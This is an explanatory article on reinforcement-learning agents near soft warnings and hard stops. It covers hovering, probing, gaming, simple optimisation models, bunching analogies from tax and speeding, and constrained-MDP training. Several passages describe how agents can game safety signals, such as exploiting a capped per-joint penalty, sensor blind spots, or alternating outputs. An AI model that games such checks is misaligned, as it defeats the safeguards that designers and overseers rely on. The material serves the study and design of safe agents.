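# How learned agents behave near soft warnings that precede hard stops

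## What are soft warnings and hard stops, and what would hovering, probing or gaming look like?

A soft warning is a signal, penalty or mild correction that begins before an agent reaches a limit and leaves the agent running. A hard stop ends the agent's run, or takes control away from it, once it crosses that limit. Designers of robots, driving systems and software agents often put a soft warning before a hard stop, expecting a small early penalty to make the agent turn back before it incurs a large one. But agents that learn might instead hover just short of the limit, probe to find where it lies, or game the warning by manipulating it without reducing the danger.

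A robot's knee joint might have a speed limit of 10 radians per second, a little over one and a half turns per second. Engineers usually train the robot's controller in simulation first, and Isaac Lab, a common simulator, has ready-made functions for both the soft warning and the hard stop. One function, in *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, penalizes a joint for speed above a chosen fraction of its limit. If the designer sets the fraction to 0.7, the penalty begins at 7 rad/s, and the warning zone runs from 7 to 10 rad/s. Another function, in *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*, ends the run when any joint exceeds its full limit.

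In reinforcement learning, which trains such controllers by trial and error, the controller is called the *agent*. At each time step, the agent observes its situation (the angles and speeds of its joints, the tilt of its body) and picks an action using a rule called its *policy*, which is usually a neural network. It then receives a *reward*, a number that is high when the robot walks as commanded, minus the speed penalty. An *episode* is one run, from a starting position until the robot finishes or something stops it. A *termination* is an ending that is part of the task itself, such as a fall or a joint exceeding its limit.

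Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for a little less, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a number such as 0.99. A robot that earns 1 point per step then has about 100 points of future reward, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a termination removes all of them. The soft-limit penalty is far smaller if its weight is modest. For a joint at speed v, it is min(max(|v| − 7, 0), 1) times a weight that the designer picks. Before weighting, it grows from 0 at 7 rad/s to 1 at 8 rad/s and stays at 1 up to 10 rad/s. Isaac Lab caps it to avoid huge penalties, but this means that going faster than 8 rad/s adds no further penalty and only the prospect of termination discourages higher speeds.

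### Kinds of warning

Some warnings give an agent information but carry no penalty. A textbook example is a can-collecting robot that can see whether its battery is high or low. The robot earns one point per can and loses three if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. It has to learn how a "low" reading bears on its future score.

Other warnings penalize the agent, as the joint-speed function does, but the point at which the penalty begins varies widely. In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020), the reward began to shrink once a joint passed 50% of its maximum position or speed, which kept violations comparatively rare but did not prevent them.

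A warning can also correct the agent's action. Standard robot software, for example, caps how fast a joint may approach a soft position limit. The highway-merging experiments in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use a shield, which replaces the car's chosen action when it would break the safety margin. The replacement is the available action with the lowest predicted risk, and the car then drives on under its own policy.

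A warning can also raise the chance of a stop. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot this way. For a leg joint, the probability that the episode ends at a given step rises from zero at 70% of the limit to 25% at the limit.

A warning zone exists only where the warning and the stop act on the same quantity at different values, and ready-made components don't guarantee this. Isaac Lab's standard joint-angle penalty starts at the same soft limit as its standard joint-angle termination, so a designer who switches on both gets a zone of zero width. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training setup that penalizes joint angles beyond their soft limits but ends the episode early if some part of the body strays more than half a metre from the motion it should copy, so the penalty gives no warning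 of that stop.

### Kinds of stop

The simplest hard stop ends the episode. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) describes one that ends it whenever a robot's hip joint turns faster than 2.0 rad/s, with no graded penalty below that speed. In simulation, ending the episode often represents a worse event. For the bicycle robot in *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), exceeding a current limit on the real machine triggers a protective shutdown, so training episodes end when the robot reaches a proxy for that limit.

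What the agent learns from a hard stop depends on whether the stop is coded as a termination or a truncation. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation of a programming interface for these experiments, defines *truncation* as an ending imposed from outside the task. After a termination, the learning rule values the last step at its reward r alone. After a truncation, it uses r + γ·max Q, where Q is the agent's estimate of what it would have gone on to earn. Gymnasium lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. A safety limit coded that way ends the run without teaching the agent to avoid the limit, because the update still counts the reward the agent expected from continuing.

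Some limits must hold at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of torque on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware. Designers can make any violation send the agent to a failure state it cannot leave, with a heavy penalty. They can also put a safety filter between the policy and the machine, with a backup controller behind it. An intervention is a correction if the filter overrides one action and then returns control to the policy, and a hard stop if the backup keeps control until the danger has passed, though the difference is one of degree.

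The last kind of stop is an exhausted budget, as when an episode runs out of steps, a battery runs flat, or a language model uses up its tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes). The agent usually cannot retreat from this kind of stop. A knee can slow from 9 rad/s to 6, but an agent that has used 90% of its steps can only choose how to use the rest. A *constrained Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form of safe reinforcement learning, also limits total cost, but the limit applies to the average over many runs, so one run can exceed it and continue. As Kushwaha and colleagues define it, the agent maximises expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a threshold d.

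### Measuring the three behaviours

*Hovering* means spending much of the time just short of a warning line or a hard stop. The simplest measure is the share of time steps spent in the warning zone. For the knee, this is the number of steps between 7 and 10 rad/s divided by the total number of steps. An agent that settles at 6.9 rad/s never enters the zone, so steps in a narrow band below the warning line need a separate count. Near-limit states are also useful data. In short highway simulations, collisions are too rare to compare, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* points out, but close approaches are common enough.

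The share is hard to interpret without a comparison, because fast walking may require fast knee movement. One can remove or move the warning and run the same task again, or compare agents that earn the same return. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) takes the second approach in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. It groups training snapshots by return and compares the pole's average largest tilt across groups. Tilts were smaller at higher returns, as one would expect when a pole near the failure angle is about to fall. An agent gains from hovering only where reward lies in the direction of the limit.

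The time until an agent first enters a warning zone is a poor measure of hovering. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) records when a simulated car first comes within 1.0 m of something (a warning event) and within 0.5 m (a proximity event). The warning part of the score is the time to the first warning event divided by four seconds, capped at 1. A car that enters the warning zone after five seconds and stays 0.6 m from an obstacle for the rest of the drive therefore gets the same full mark on this part as a car that never enters the zone.

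*Probing* means acting to find out where a threshold lies or what crossing it does. Probing produces crossings followed by retreats, but so do noise and the random exploration that reinforcement learning depends on. Before calling a crossing deliberate, an experimenter would want to see that crossings are more frequent than noise of the same size produces, and that the agent's later behaviour depends on what the crossing revealed. One check is to move the threshold between episodes, because an agent that probes should find the new threshold and adjust to it.

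*Gaming* means changing the signal, or exploiting how it is measured, without reducing the risk it stands for. Detecting it requires a record of the risk that does not come from the signal. The knee charge can be gamed because its cap applies to each joint separately. Three joints at 8 rad/s incur 3 units. One joint just under 10 rad/s and two at 7 incur 1 unit for practically the same total overspeed, with one joint almost at its limit. Sensor limitations can also be exploited. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the distance estimate comes from video, and the point where an obstacle meets the ground can drop out of view just before contact. The system has an extra rule for objects that appear large at the bottom of the image. Without such a rule, driving closer could switch the warning off.

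### Why a low violation rate is not enough

The usual safety measure is the violation rate, the share of steps or episodes in which the agent crosses the limit. It is zero both for a knee that runs at 5 rad/s and for one that runs at 9.9. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about cost limits, since a policy with plenty of slack and a policy right at the boundary satisfy the same inequality. The violation rate also misses probing at the warning line, because crossing that line at 7 rad/s does not break the limit. If the same sensor feeds both the warning and the safety statistics, successful gaming makes the statistics look better.

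Collision rates in driving research have this problem. According to *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a car that keeps a wide margin gets the same label as one that avoids contact by a fraction of a second. The paper also notes that in one simulation contest, a policy that never moves has no collisions but isn't safe. Its proposed score rises with how closely and how persistently the car approaches an unsafe state. Robot-arm benchmarks have similar trouble. *SafeManip* (2026) notes that a per-episode violation rate doesn't distinguish a brief lapse from a sustained one, and that a robot that stalls early looks safe because it had less opportunity to violate a limit. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), contact forces of 201 and 500 newtons each count as one violation of a 200-newton ceiling, while 20 and 199 newtons both count as no violation.

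A safety filter makes the violation rate even harder to interpret. Learned controllers in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) broke constraints in 0.6 to 7.0% of episodes without the filter, and in none with it in the standard evaluation. But the filter let through between 4.4% and 97.1% of the learned proposals for a robot arm, depending on how strict its cost test was. At the low end, a record without violations would mostly reflect the backup plan. The share of overridden actions should therefore be reported with the violation rate, but it also needs careful interpretation because many of these rejections came from a test of cost, not of safety.

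### When hovering is harmless and when it is not

Hovering isn't necessarily a fault, because many limits include a safety margin. Panchal and colleagues set their leg-joint limits near the speeds they measured in an ordinary walking controller, not at the speed where a joint breaks. Running a joint at 9.9 rad/s under such a limit of 10 rad/s poses no particular danger.

Noise can push a policy that runs just below a limit over it. Suppose the actual speed varies independently at each step around the policy's target, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 rad/s. With a target of 9.5 rad/s, about one 500-step episode in 7,000 crosses 10 rad/s. With a target of 9.7, about half of them do. Sensing errors can also cause violations. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) argues that where more reward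 lies beyond the limit, the best permitted policy is vulnerable to such errors because it sits on the safety boundary. Training can give policies some tolerance to noise. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that policies trained with both failure penalties and a bonus for varied actions operated safely under stronger action noise than they had encountered in training.

Delay is worse, because the agent must then act well before it reaches the official limit. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m from an obstacle, has not violated any limit yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision by braking. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) maps where braking becomes too late at each speed in an emergency-braking task by simulating full braking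 from a grid of distances and speeds. Luo and colleagues use the same logic, starting from a required safety time that is the sum of reaction time, closing speed divided by available deceleration, and a margin for uncertainty.

The designer may also set the limit in the wrong place. If a joint starts to fail at 9 rad/s but the limit is set at 10, an agent hovering at 9.9 damages the joint from the first step, while the violation rate stays at zero.

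### Learning from a stop and reading about one

Hard stops shape an agent's policy during training. As many episodes end early, the estimates of future reward near the limit fall, and the policy shifts away from the actions that led there. The penalty and the termination may both be absent by the time a robot walks on real ground. Panchal and colleagues' humanoid receives its joint positions and velocities but no warning flag, so whatever keeps its joints slow is already in the network.

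A language-model agent whose instructions include a line about its remaining token budget reads the warning as text while it works. The warning doesn't change its weights, and perhaps no stop has ever reduced its reward. Its response depends on what earlier training taught it to do with sentences of that kind. Rewording the warning might change the response, which could not happen with the robot.

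Many agents fall in between. Gymnasium requires that a task with a built-in time limit show the agent how much time remains, because the same situation may call for different actions with 400 steps left than with 4. An agent trained with a visible clock has both experience of the stop and a signal to read. An experimenter can then set the clock wrong without moving the real stop, and see how far the agent follows the clock.

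## Where does a reward-maximising agent settle when a warning zone precedes a hard stop?

An agent that maximises reward settles where a little more reward is no longer worth the extra penalty and extra risk of a stop. Depending on the shape of the penalty, that point can be at the warning line, inside the warning zone, or almost as close to the hard stop as it would be with no warning. An invented model with a single choice illustrates all three cases, and readers can check every number in a spreadsheet.

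The agent picks a level x, which could be a speed or a motor's power, and earns x points per step. The actual level at each step is x plus noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The run ends if the actual level exceeds H = 100. Later rewards are discounted as in the robot example, here by g = 0.99 per step. Write q(x) for the chance that a given step ends the run. The agent collects x now, and with probability 1 − q it is in the same position one step later, so the value V of the run satisfies V = x + g(1 − q)V. Solving for V gives

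V = x / (1 − g + g·q(x)).

The risk of a stop therefore works like heavier discounting. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a discount factor of g already reflects an assumed chance of 1 − g that the interaction ends at the next step, which is 1% here. The hard stop adds q to that chance. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea in a training method that adjusts the discount factor according to the estimated chance that an outside observer will end the episode. That observer keeps a running total of bad behaviour, whereas the stop in this model depends only on the current level.

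### With only a hard stop

Suppose s = 2 and there is no warning. At x = 80, a stop almost never happens, and the run is worth 8,000 points. At 95, the agent earns more per step, but about one step in 160 ends the run, and the run's value drops to 5,883. At 98, the run is worth only 587. The run is worth the most, 9,177 points, at about 92.3, where roughly one step in 18,600 ends it.

Even with no warning zone, the agent thus leaves a margin of 7.7 units. At 92.3, raising x by 0.01 earns 0.01 points more per step. It also adds about 1.1 in a million to the chance of losing about 9,085 points, an expected loss of 0.01 points that cancels the gain. A more short-sighted agent has less to lose, so it settles closer to the stop. The best level is 93.6 with g = 0.9 and 91.1 with g = 0.999.

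### A warning that only informs

A warning light that carries no penalty can still change behaviour if it helps the agent control itself. Suppose the light lets the agent catch drift early, which halves the noise from s = 2 to s = 1. The best level then rises from 92.3 to about 95.9, nearer the stop, but the chance of a stop per step still falls by more than half, to about 1 in 40,600. If the agent had stayed at 92.3, that chance would have fallen to around 5 in a million billion. The agent therefore uses nearly all of the improved control to gain reward and only a little to reduce the risk of a stop.

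A chemical plant is usually most profitable when it runs right at one or more of its limits, but operators deliberately keep some distance from them, called *back-off*, so that disturbances don't push the plant over. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the best back-off depends on how the plant responds, how it is controlled, and how large the expected disturbances are. Jan, Narasimhan and Skogestad, in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, design a controller that compensates for disturbances in order to shrink the back-off. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) applies back-off to learning agents by tightening the limits that the agent perceives. Large back-offs there keep the agent within the real limits but reduce its performance, and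 small ones may not prevent violations.

Researchers disagree about whether people respond to safety equipment in this way. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some of this offsetting, but the direct benefit of the devices appeared to be much larger. The model is closer to Crandall and Graham's result, because the agent moves towards the limit but still has fewer stops.

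That conclusion depends on the hard stop being in the right place. Suppose damage begins at 95 but the designer mistakenly set the stop at 100. The agent with a warning light is stopped less often, but it exceeds 95 on about 83% of steps, compared with about 8% for the agent without one.

### A warning that charges

With s = 2 again and a warning zone that begins at W = 80, the agent loses p points per step for each unit by which its chosen level exceeds 80. With p = 0.5, the best level is about 91.9, only slightly below the 92.3 without the charge. The agent still gains half a point from every extra unit, so it keeps raising the level until the risk of a stop rises steeply.

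When p is above 1, the penalty for each unit beyond 80 exceeds the reward, so the best level is exactly 80. The agent settles at 91.2 when p = 0.9 and at 90.2 when p = 0.99, then drops abruptly to 80 once p passes 1. A penalty proportional to the excess therefore works almost like a switch, and the value of p at which behaviour changes depends on the task's reward per unit. If the designer fixes p at 1, an agent whose task gives 0.9 points per unit stays at 80, and one whose task gives 1.1 goes to 91.2.

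A penalty that steepens gives an intermediate result. If the penalty is 0.1 × (x − 80)², one more unit adds a penalty of 0.2 × (x − 80), which reaches 1 at x = 85. The agent settles there, inside the warning zone and far from the stop. Halving the coefficient to 0.05 moves the agent to about 90. At 0.01 the penalty is too weak to matter much, and the best level is 92.1. Penalties used on robots often steepen towards the limit in a similar way.

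| Set-up | Best level x | Chance of a stop per step | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only, s = 2 | 92.3 | 1 in 18,600 | 9,177 |
| Warning that only informs, s = 1 | 95.9 | 1 in 40,600 | 9,571 |
| Charge of 0.5 per unit above 80 | 91.9 | 1 in 36,100 | 8,573 |
| Charge of more than 1 per unit above 80 | 80 | practically zero | 8,000 |
| Charge of 0.1 × (x − 80)² | 85 | practically zero | 8,250 |

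One rule covers every row. If c(x) is the charge, the agent stops raising x where

marginal reward = c′(x) + g·q′(x)·V(x).

The left side is 1 in this model. On the right, c′(x) is the extra charge for a little more x, and the last term is the marginal risk, which is the extra chance of a stop multiplied by what a stop would forfeit. With p = 0.5, c′(x) is 0.5, so the marginal risk must make up the other 0.5, which it does only near 92. With the steepening charge, the two sides are equal at 85, where c′(x) makes up practically all of the 1. At a corner such as 80 with p = 2, the right side jumps from almost 0 to 2, so the two sides are never equal and the agent stays at the corner.

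Measuring hovering by the share of steps in the warning zone makes some of these agents hard to tell apart. The actual level is above 80 on over 99% of steps for the agent at 85 and on practically all steps for the agent at 92.3. The agent at 80 is in the zone on half of its steps because of noise. Distance from the hard stop separates the three much better.

#### Jumps and caps

A warning can also carry a fixed penalty. Suppose the agent loses F points on every step for which it chooses a level above 80. If F is more than about 11.8, the agent stays at 80. If F is less, it goes to about 92.3, the level it would choose without the penalty. It never chooses a level just above 80, because it would lose all F points for very little extra reward.

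A cap on the penalty can also lead the agent to run through the warning zone. If the penalty is 2 points per unit above 80, up to a maximum of 5, it reaches the maximum at 82.5 and going further adds nothing to it. At 92.3 the agent earns 87.3 points per step after the penalty, compared with 80 at the warning line, so it runs through the zone. Whether a robot would do the same under Isaac Lab's capped speed penalty depends on the penalty's weight and on how much reward faster movement brings.

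Penalties that the agent can't avoid are worse, because if they exceed the task reward they can make the hard stop the agent's goal. Suppose the agent can go as high as 110 and a faulty warning deducts 120 points on every step whatever it does. Staying at 80 loses a net 40 points per step, or 4,000 over the discounted run, while jumping to 110 loses a net 10 points and ends the run at once. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test tasks for learning algorithms, isolates this incentive in a three-state environment where the agent can either keep going or move to an ending. The agent should keep going when every step earns +1 and end the episode early when every step earns −1.

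### Bunching by taxpayers and drivers

Economists have studied similar choices for years in tax schedules, which have many thresholds. *Bunching* (2016), a review of this work, distinguishes a *kink*, where the slope of a schedule changes, from a *notch*, where its level jumps. A higher tax rate on income above a threshold creates a kink, as does the charge per unit above 80. A tax bill that jumps by a fixed sum creates a notch, as does the fee F. Economists call the crowding of people at such a threshold bunching, and it is the counterpart of an agent hovering at a warning line.

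*Identification of Causal Effects with a Bunching Design* (2025) shows that a person's best choice is the kink itself when two conditions hold. They would choose a level at or above the kink if the schedule below it applied everywhere, and a level at or below the kink if the schedule above it applied everywhere. In the model, the kink is at 80, and the agent would choose 92.3 under the lower schedule. With p = 0.5, it would choose 91.9 under the upper schedule, which is still above 80, so it doesn't bunch at the kink. With p = 2, every additional unit loses a point under the upper schedule, so the agent would choose the lowest possible level under that schedule. Both conditions then hold, and the agent stays at 80.

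Real taxpayers bunch much less than this theory predicts. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found bunching in US tax returns at only two kinks. One was the income where tax liability begins. The other was the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, where the bunching was clear but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could account for the tax credit results, so some people at that kink may have adjusted the income they reported rather than the income they earned, which would count as gaming in an agent.

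Notches produce stronger reactions than kinks. Pakistan's income tax applied a higher rate to a person's whole income once it crossed a threshold. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) found large, sharp bunching just below these thresholds and fewer taxpayers than expected just above them. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one that in effect replaced each notch with a kink. The bunching at the old thresholds disappeared, and any bunching at the new kinks was small and not statistically significant. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) reports other researchers' finding that people subject to France's wealth tax did not bunch where the tax rate changed, but bunched sharply at thresholds where they had to supply more information.

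These findings suggest that a gentle change in slope may have no visible effect on people, even where theory predicts one. They are weaker evidence about trained agents, because a taxpayer may not know the tax schedule and can't easily fine-tune a salary, while an agent may take millions of steps under the same penalty. The agent may come closer to the theoretical optimum, including the undesirable behaviour of ignoring a small penalty and continuing right up to the hard stop.

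In the basic theory, people bunch exactly at the kink. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that in real data they are usually spread around it. They explain the spread by assuming that people choose among scattered income opportunities and take one near their target. South African firms with paid tax practitioners were less spread out, which suggests more precise targeting. Both individuals and small firms treated the lowest kink, where tax first becomes due, like a notch. This could reflect the hassle of paying any tax, or a mistaken belief that crossing the line raises the tax on all their income.

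Noise has a related effect in the model if the charge applies to the actual level instead of the chosen one. The agent is then charged on some steps even when it aims below 80, so the expected charge rises in a smooth curve around 80 instead of having a corner there. The best level to aim for is 82.7 at p = 1.1, 80 at p = 2 and 78.7 at p = 4. A steep charge therefore makes the agent aim slightly below the warning line, which a charge on the chosen level never does.

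Speeding fines are closer to a safety warning than taxes are. German fines rise in steps, and Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, examined about 155,000 speeding tickets and 290,000 other speed measurements. In a survey of about 1,000 people with driving licences, most understood the steps. Of those who admitted to speeding, 85% said they would drive slightly below one of the cutoffs. The measured bunching below the cutoffs was modest, and there was none at the very high cutoffs or, in the data that covered all drivers, at the speed limit itself.

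Part of the explanation is that drivers can't aim for an exact speed. A speedometer may legally show up to 13% more than the true speed, and only about a third of drivers knew the exact tolerance that the police subtract. The incentive also depends on the chance of being caught, which drivers may underestimate. Drivers still responded to a larger step in the fine. In 2009 the step at 20 km/h over the limit rose from €33.50 to €63.50, several higher fines also rose, and the share of vehicles exceeding the limit by more than 20 km/h fell by about 25%.

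Bunching alone doesn't show how strongly someone responds to incentives. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) notes that even the full distribution of taxable income around a kink doesn't identify that response without further assumptions about people's preferences. Similarly, when an agent settles at 80, p could be 1.01 or 100. If the task's reward per unit doubled, the agent would stay at 80 only in the second case.

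### Agents that differ from the model

#### Risk aversion

A risk-averse agent can be modelled as one that counts a stop as worse than the loss of the reward it forfeits. If the agent treats a stop as twice as bad as that loss, the best level without a warning falls from 92.3 to 91.9, and if ten times as bad, to 91.1. The effect is small because the tail of a bell curve is so thin that lowering the level slightly removes most of the risk.

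The agent has to stay further below the hard stop when disturbances have fatter tails. Under a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values for the same standard deviation, the best level is 88.7, or 85.4 for an agent that gives stops ten times the weight. Heavy penalties for stops therefore work best where large disturbances are reasonably common. Risk aversion hardly matters at the warning line, because a stop from 80 is already so unlikely. Traxler and colleagues also conclude that risk aversion would not qualitatively change their analysis of speeding, provided that a driver's enjoyment of speed and dislike of penalties don't affect each other.

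#### Imperfect learning

Overshooting the best level loses much more value than undershooting it by the same distance. With only a hard stop, the best level is 92.3, and choosing 90 loses about 2% of the value while choosing 94.5 loses about 20%. But stops are rare at 92.3. An agent that ran there for 10,000 steps would have a better than even chance of never seeing one, and could easily conclude that it had room to go higher. The model also assumes that the agent knows where W and H are, which a learning agent may have to find out.

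When the charge p is close to 1, the agent has only small differences in reward to learn from. At p = 0.99, the best level, 90.2, earns about 8,010 points, while 80 earns 8,000. A learner with noisy estimates could settle almost anywhere between them. A designer who wants a predictable result needs a charge well above the marginal reward.

Exploration during training can also change where the agent settles. If the agent adds random variation as large as the existing noise, the total standard deviation rises to about 2.8 and the best level becomes 89.3 instead of 92.3. *Q-learning* should still learn 92.3, because it estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step onwards. *SARSA* should learn 89.3, because it estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its random moves.

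The standard demonstration is *cliff walking*, where an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side. Each step loses a point, and the shortest path runs along the edge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Q-learning finds this path even though its exploratory moves sometimes take it over the edge, while SARSA learns a longer path further away. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) compared Q-learning with a close relative of SARSA and found the same difference. Its own method, G-learning, was even better at avoiding the cliff. G-learning penalises precise action choices, which walking beside a cliff requires because the agent must rule out every move towards it.

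The extra distance may not last. According to the survey, SARSA converges to the same values as Q-learning if exploration fades in the right way. In the model, such an agent would move from 89.3 back up to 92.3 as its random moves became rarer and stopped. A designer can't count on a margin that comes from exploration during training to last afterwards.

#### Misjudged noise

Underestimating the noise lowers the value of a run far more than overestimating it. If the agent believes that s = 2 when it is really 3, it sits at 92.3 instead of the best level, 88.7, and the run is worth 6,207 points instead of 8,798. The agent expects a stop in about 3% of 500-step runs, but the true figure is about 91%. If it believes that s = 3 when it is really 2, the run loses only about 3% of its value.

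Trusting the warning too much causes the same problem. If the agent thinks the warning light has halved the noise when it hasn't, it runs at 95.9 while s is still 2. Each step then has about a 1 in 47 chance of ending the run, and the run's value falls to 3,096, about a third of what the agent would have earned without the light. For an agent at 80, the chance of a stop is less than one in a million per step, even if the noise is twice what it believes.

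#### Agents that do not maximise reward

Some agents don't take penalties into account when they act. An agent that copies human operators will run wherever the operators ran, and one that aims for a fixed output of 75 will never reach the warning zone. Doubling p won't change either agent's behaviour unless further training makes it respond to the penalty.

Kleven and Waseem measured this kind of unresponsiveness in people. Nobody should choose an income in the range just above a notch, because earning a little less would leave them with more money after tax and more free time. About 90% of wage earners in those ranges, and 50 to 80% of the self-employed, did not respond to the notch. People with experience of filing tax returns were less likely to have incomes in those ranges, so inattention and misunderstanding probably played a part.

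The method could be adapted to agents. With a fixed penalty of 5 points for choosing a level above 80, every choice between 80 and 85 earns less than choosing 80 and carries slightly more risk. An agent that keeps choosing 83 is not maximising this reward, whatever its attitude to risk. It may have learned too little or be following some other rule. An experimenter would need to record the chosen level, because noise alone can push the actual level into that range.

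Agents can also maximise reward by varying x, which the model holds constant. In *The AI Economist* (2020), simulated workers learned to earn under tax schedules set by another learning system or a formula. Where the top tax rates were lower, workers alternated between high and low incomes between tax periods and paid less tax than they would have on a steady income. They exploited the shape of the schedule rather than bunching at a threshold. Under the charge capped at 5 points, an agent that needed an average level of 86 could do the same. It would lose 5 points per step by holding 86, but an average of only 2.5 by alternating between 80 and 92. Alternating would also bring it close to the hard stop on every second step.

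## Do agents trained under a cost limit end up at the limit?

In theory, an agent trained under a cost limit ends up at the limit whenever staying below it means giving up reward. In experiments, average costs often end up close to the limit, but some are at least twice the limit and others are near zero. Even when the average is exactly at the limit, individual episodes can go far over it.

These experiments use constrained Markov decision processes, which cap an agent's expected total cost at a limit d. The cost might be 1 for each step in which a robot touches an obstacle. The usual way to solve such a problem is to fold the limit into the objective. If R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) its expected total cost, this gives the Lagrangian:

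L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost. In the last section, the designer had to choose the charge p without knowing how much reward the task gave per unit. Here, training searches for a penalty at which the agent just meets the limit. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, once λ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which it receives the reward minus λ times the cost at each step. The penalty applies from the first unit of cost, and nothing happens when an episode's total passes d. The experiments therefore show how learners respond to a limit on average cost, but not what an agent does in a warning zone before a hard stop.

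### Why the best policy uses the whole limit

Suppose an agent can follow a safe policy, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0 per episode, or a risky one, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 50. The limit on average cost is 25. If the agent follows the risky policy in a share p of its episodes, its average reward is 10 + 10p and its average cost is 50p. The limit allows a share of at most one half, which gives an average reward of 15 and an average cost of 25. With any smaller share, the agent could earn more reward by following the risky policy slightly more often.

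The agent is indifferent to taking the risky policy when the penalty rate λ is 0.2, because a risky episode then brings 10 extra points of reward and 50 × 0.2 = 10 points of extra penalties. At a lower λ, it should always take the risky policy, and at a higher λ, it should never do so.

This agent is at the limit of 25 only on average. Half of its episodes cost nothing and the other half cost 50, so no episode ends near the limit. A policy that cost exactly 25 in every episode would satisfy the same constraint, and we couldn't distinguish the two by measuring average cost.

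The general rule is *complementary slackness*. At the best solution, λ(C(π) − d) = 0, so either the multiplier λ is zero or the policy's cost C(π) equals the limit d. If the limit doesn't bind, λ is zero, and an agent whose most rewarding policy costs 12 has no reason to move up to a limit of 25. Fan and colleagues prove that if every policy that would be best without a limit exceeds it, then every best permitted policy costs exactly d. Their proof generalises the example by showing that, for any policy that costs less than d, mixing in a little of the policy that would be best without a limit raises the reward while keeping the cost within the limit.

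The theorem covers all possible policies in a problem with finitely many states and actions. A neural network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may get stuck before reaching it. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a simulated robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Two existing methods settled well inside the limit. Their new method stayed closer to the limit and earned more reward, because it pushes the cost up whenever the policy is below the limit.

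### Why cost overshoots during training

The training procedure doesn't know the right price in advance. It runs some episodes, measures their average cost, and changes the price in proportion to the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(C − d)).

It then adjusts the policy slightly using the new penalty weight and repeats. However, the weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even when the cost is already falling.

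The two-policy example shows the effect if the agent starts with half of its episodes risky and a price of zero. At each update, the price rises by 0.002 for every unit of average cost above 25, or falls by 0.002 for every unit below. The risky share then changes by 0.01 × (10 − 50λ), where the bracket is the net gain from making one more episode risky. The agent starts with the right mixture, but because the price is zero, it takes more risks. After 7 updates the average cost is 47.5. After 14 updates it is back at 25, but the price has reached 0.4, twice the right value, so the agent keeps becoming more cautious. After 21 updates the average cost is 2.5 and the price is falling. The cycle then repeats, and in this example it never dies out.

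The cost averages about 25 over a full cycle, so the learner appears to meet its limit. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call this a cancellation of errors. An episode 10 over the limit and one 10 under it add up to zero violation. They propose adding up only the excesses, which gives 10. Their algorithm keeps this stricter total small relative to the number of episodes, but it applies only to small problems with a finite set of states and needs a policy known to be safe from the start.

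#### The PID Lagrangian method

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the standard price update as *integral control*, which responds to the accumulated error. Engineers have long known that integral control oscillates when badly tuned, and that two further terms can steady it. A *proportional* term responds to the current excess, and a *derivative* term responds to how fast the cost is rising. With all three, the price becomes

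λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost).

In the two-policy example, adding 0.01 to the price for each unit of current excess stops the cycle. The cost peaks at about 37, dips to just under 24 and settles at 25.

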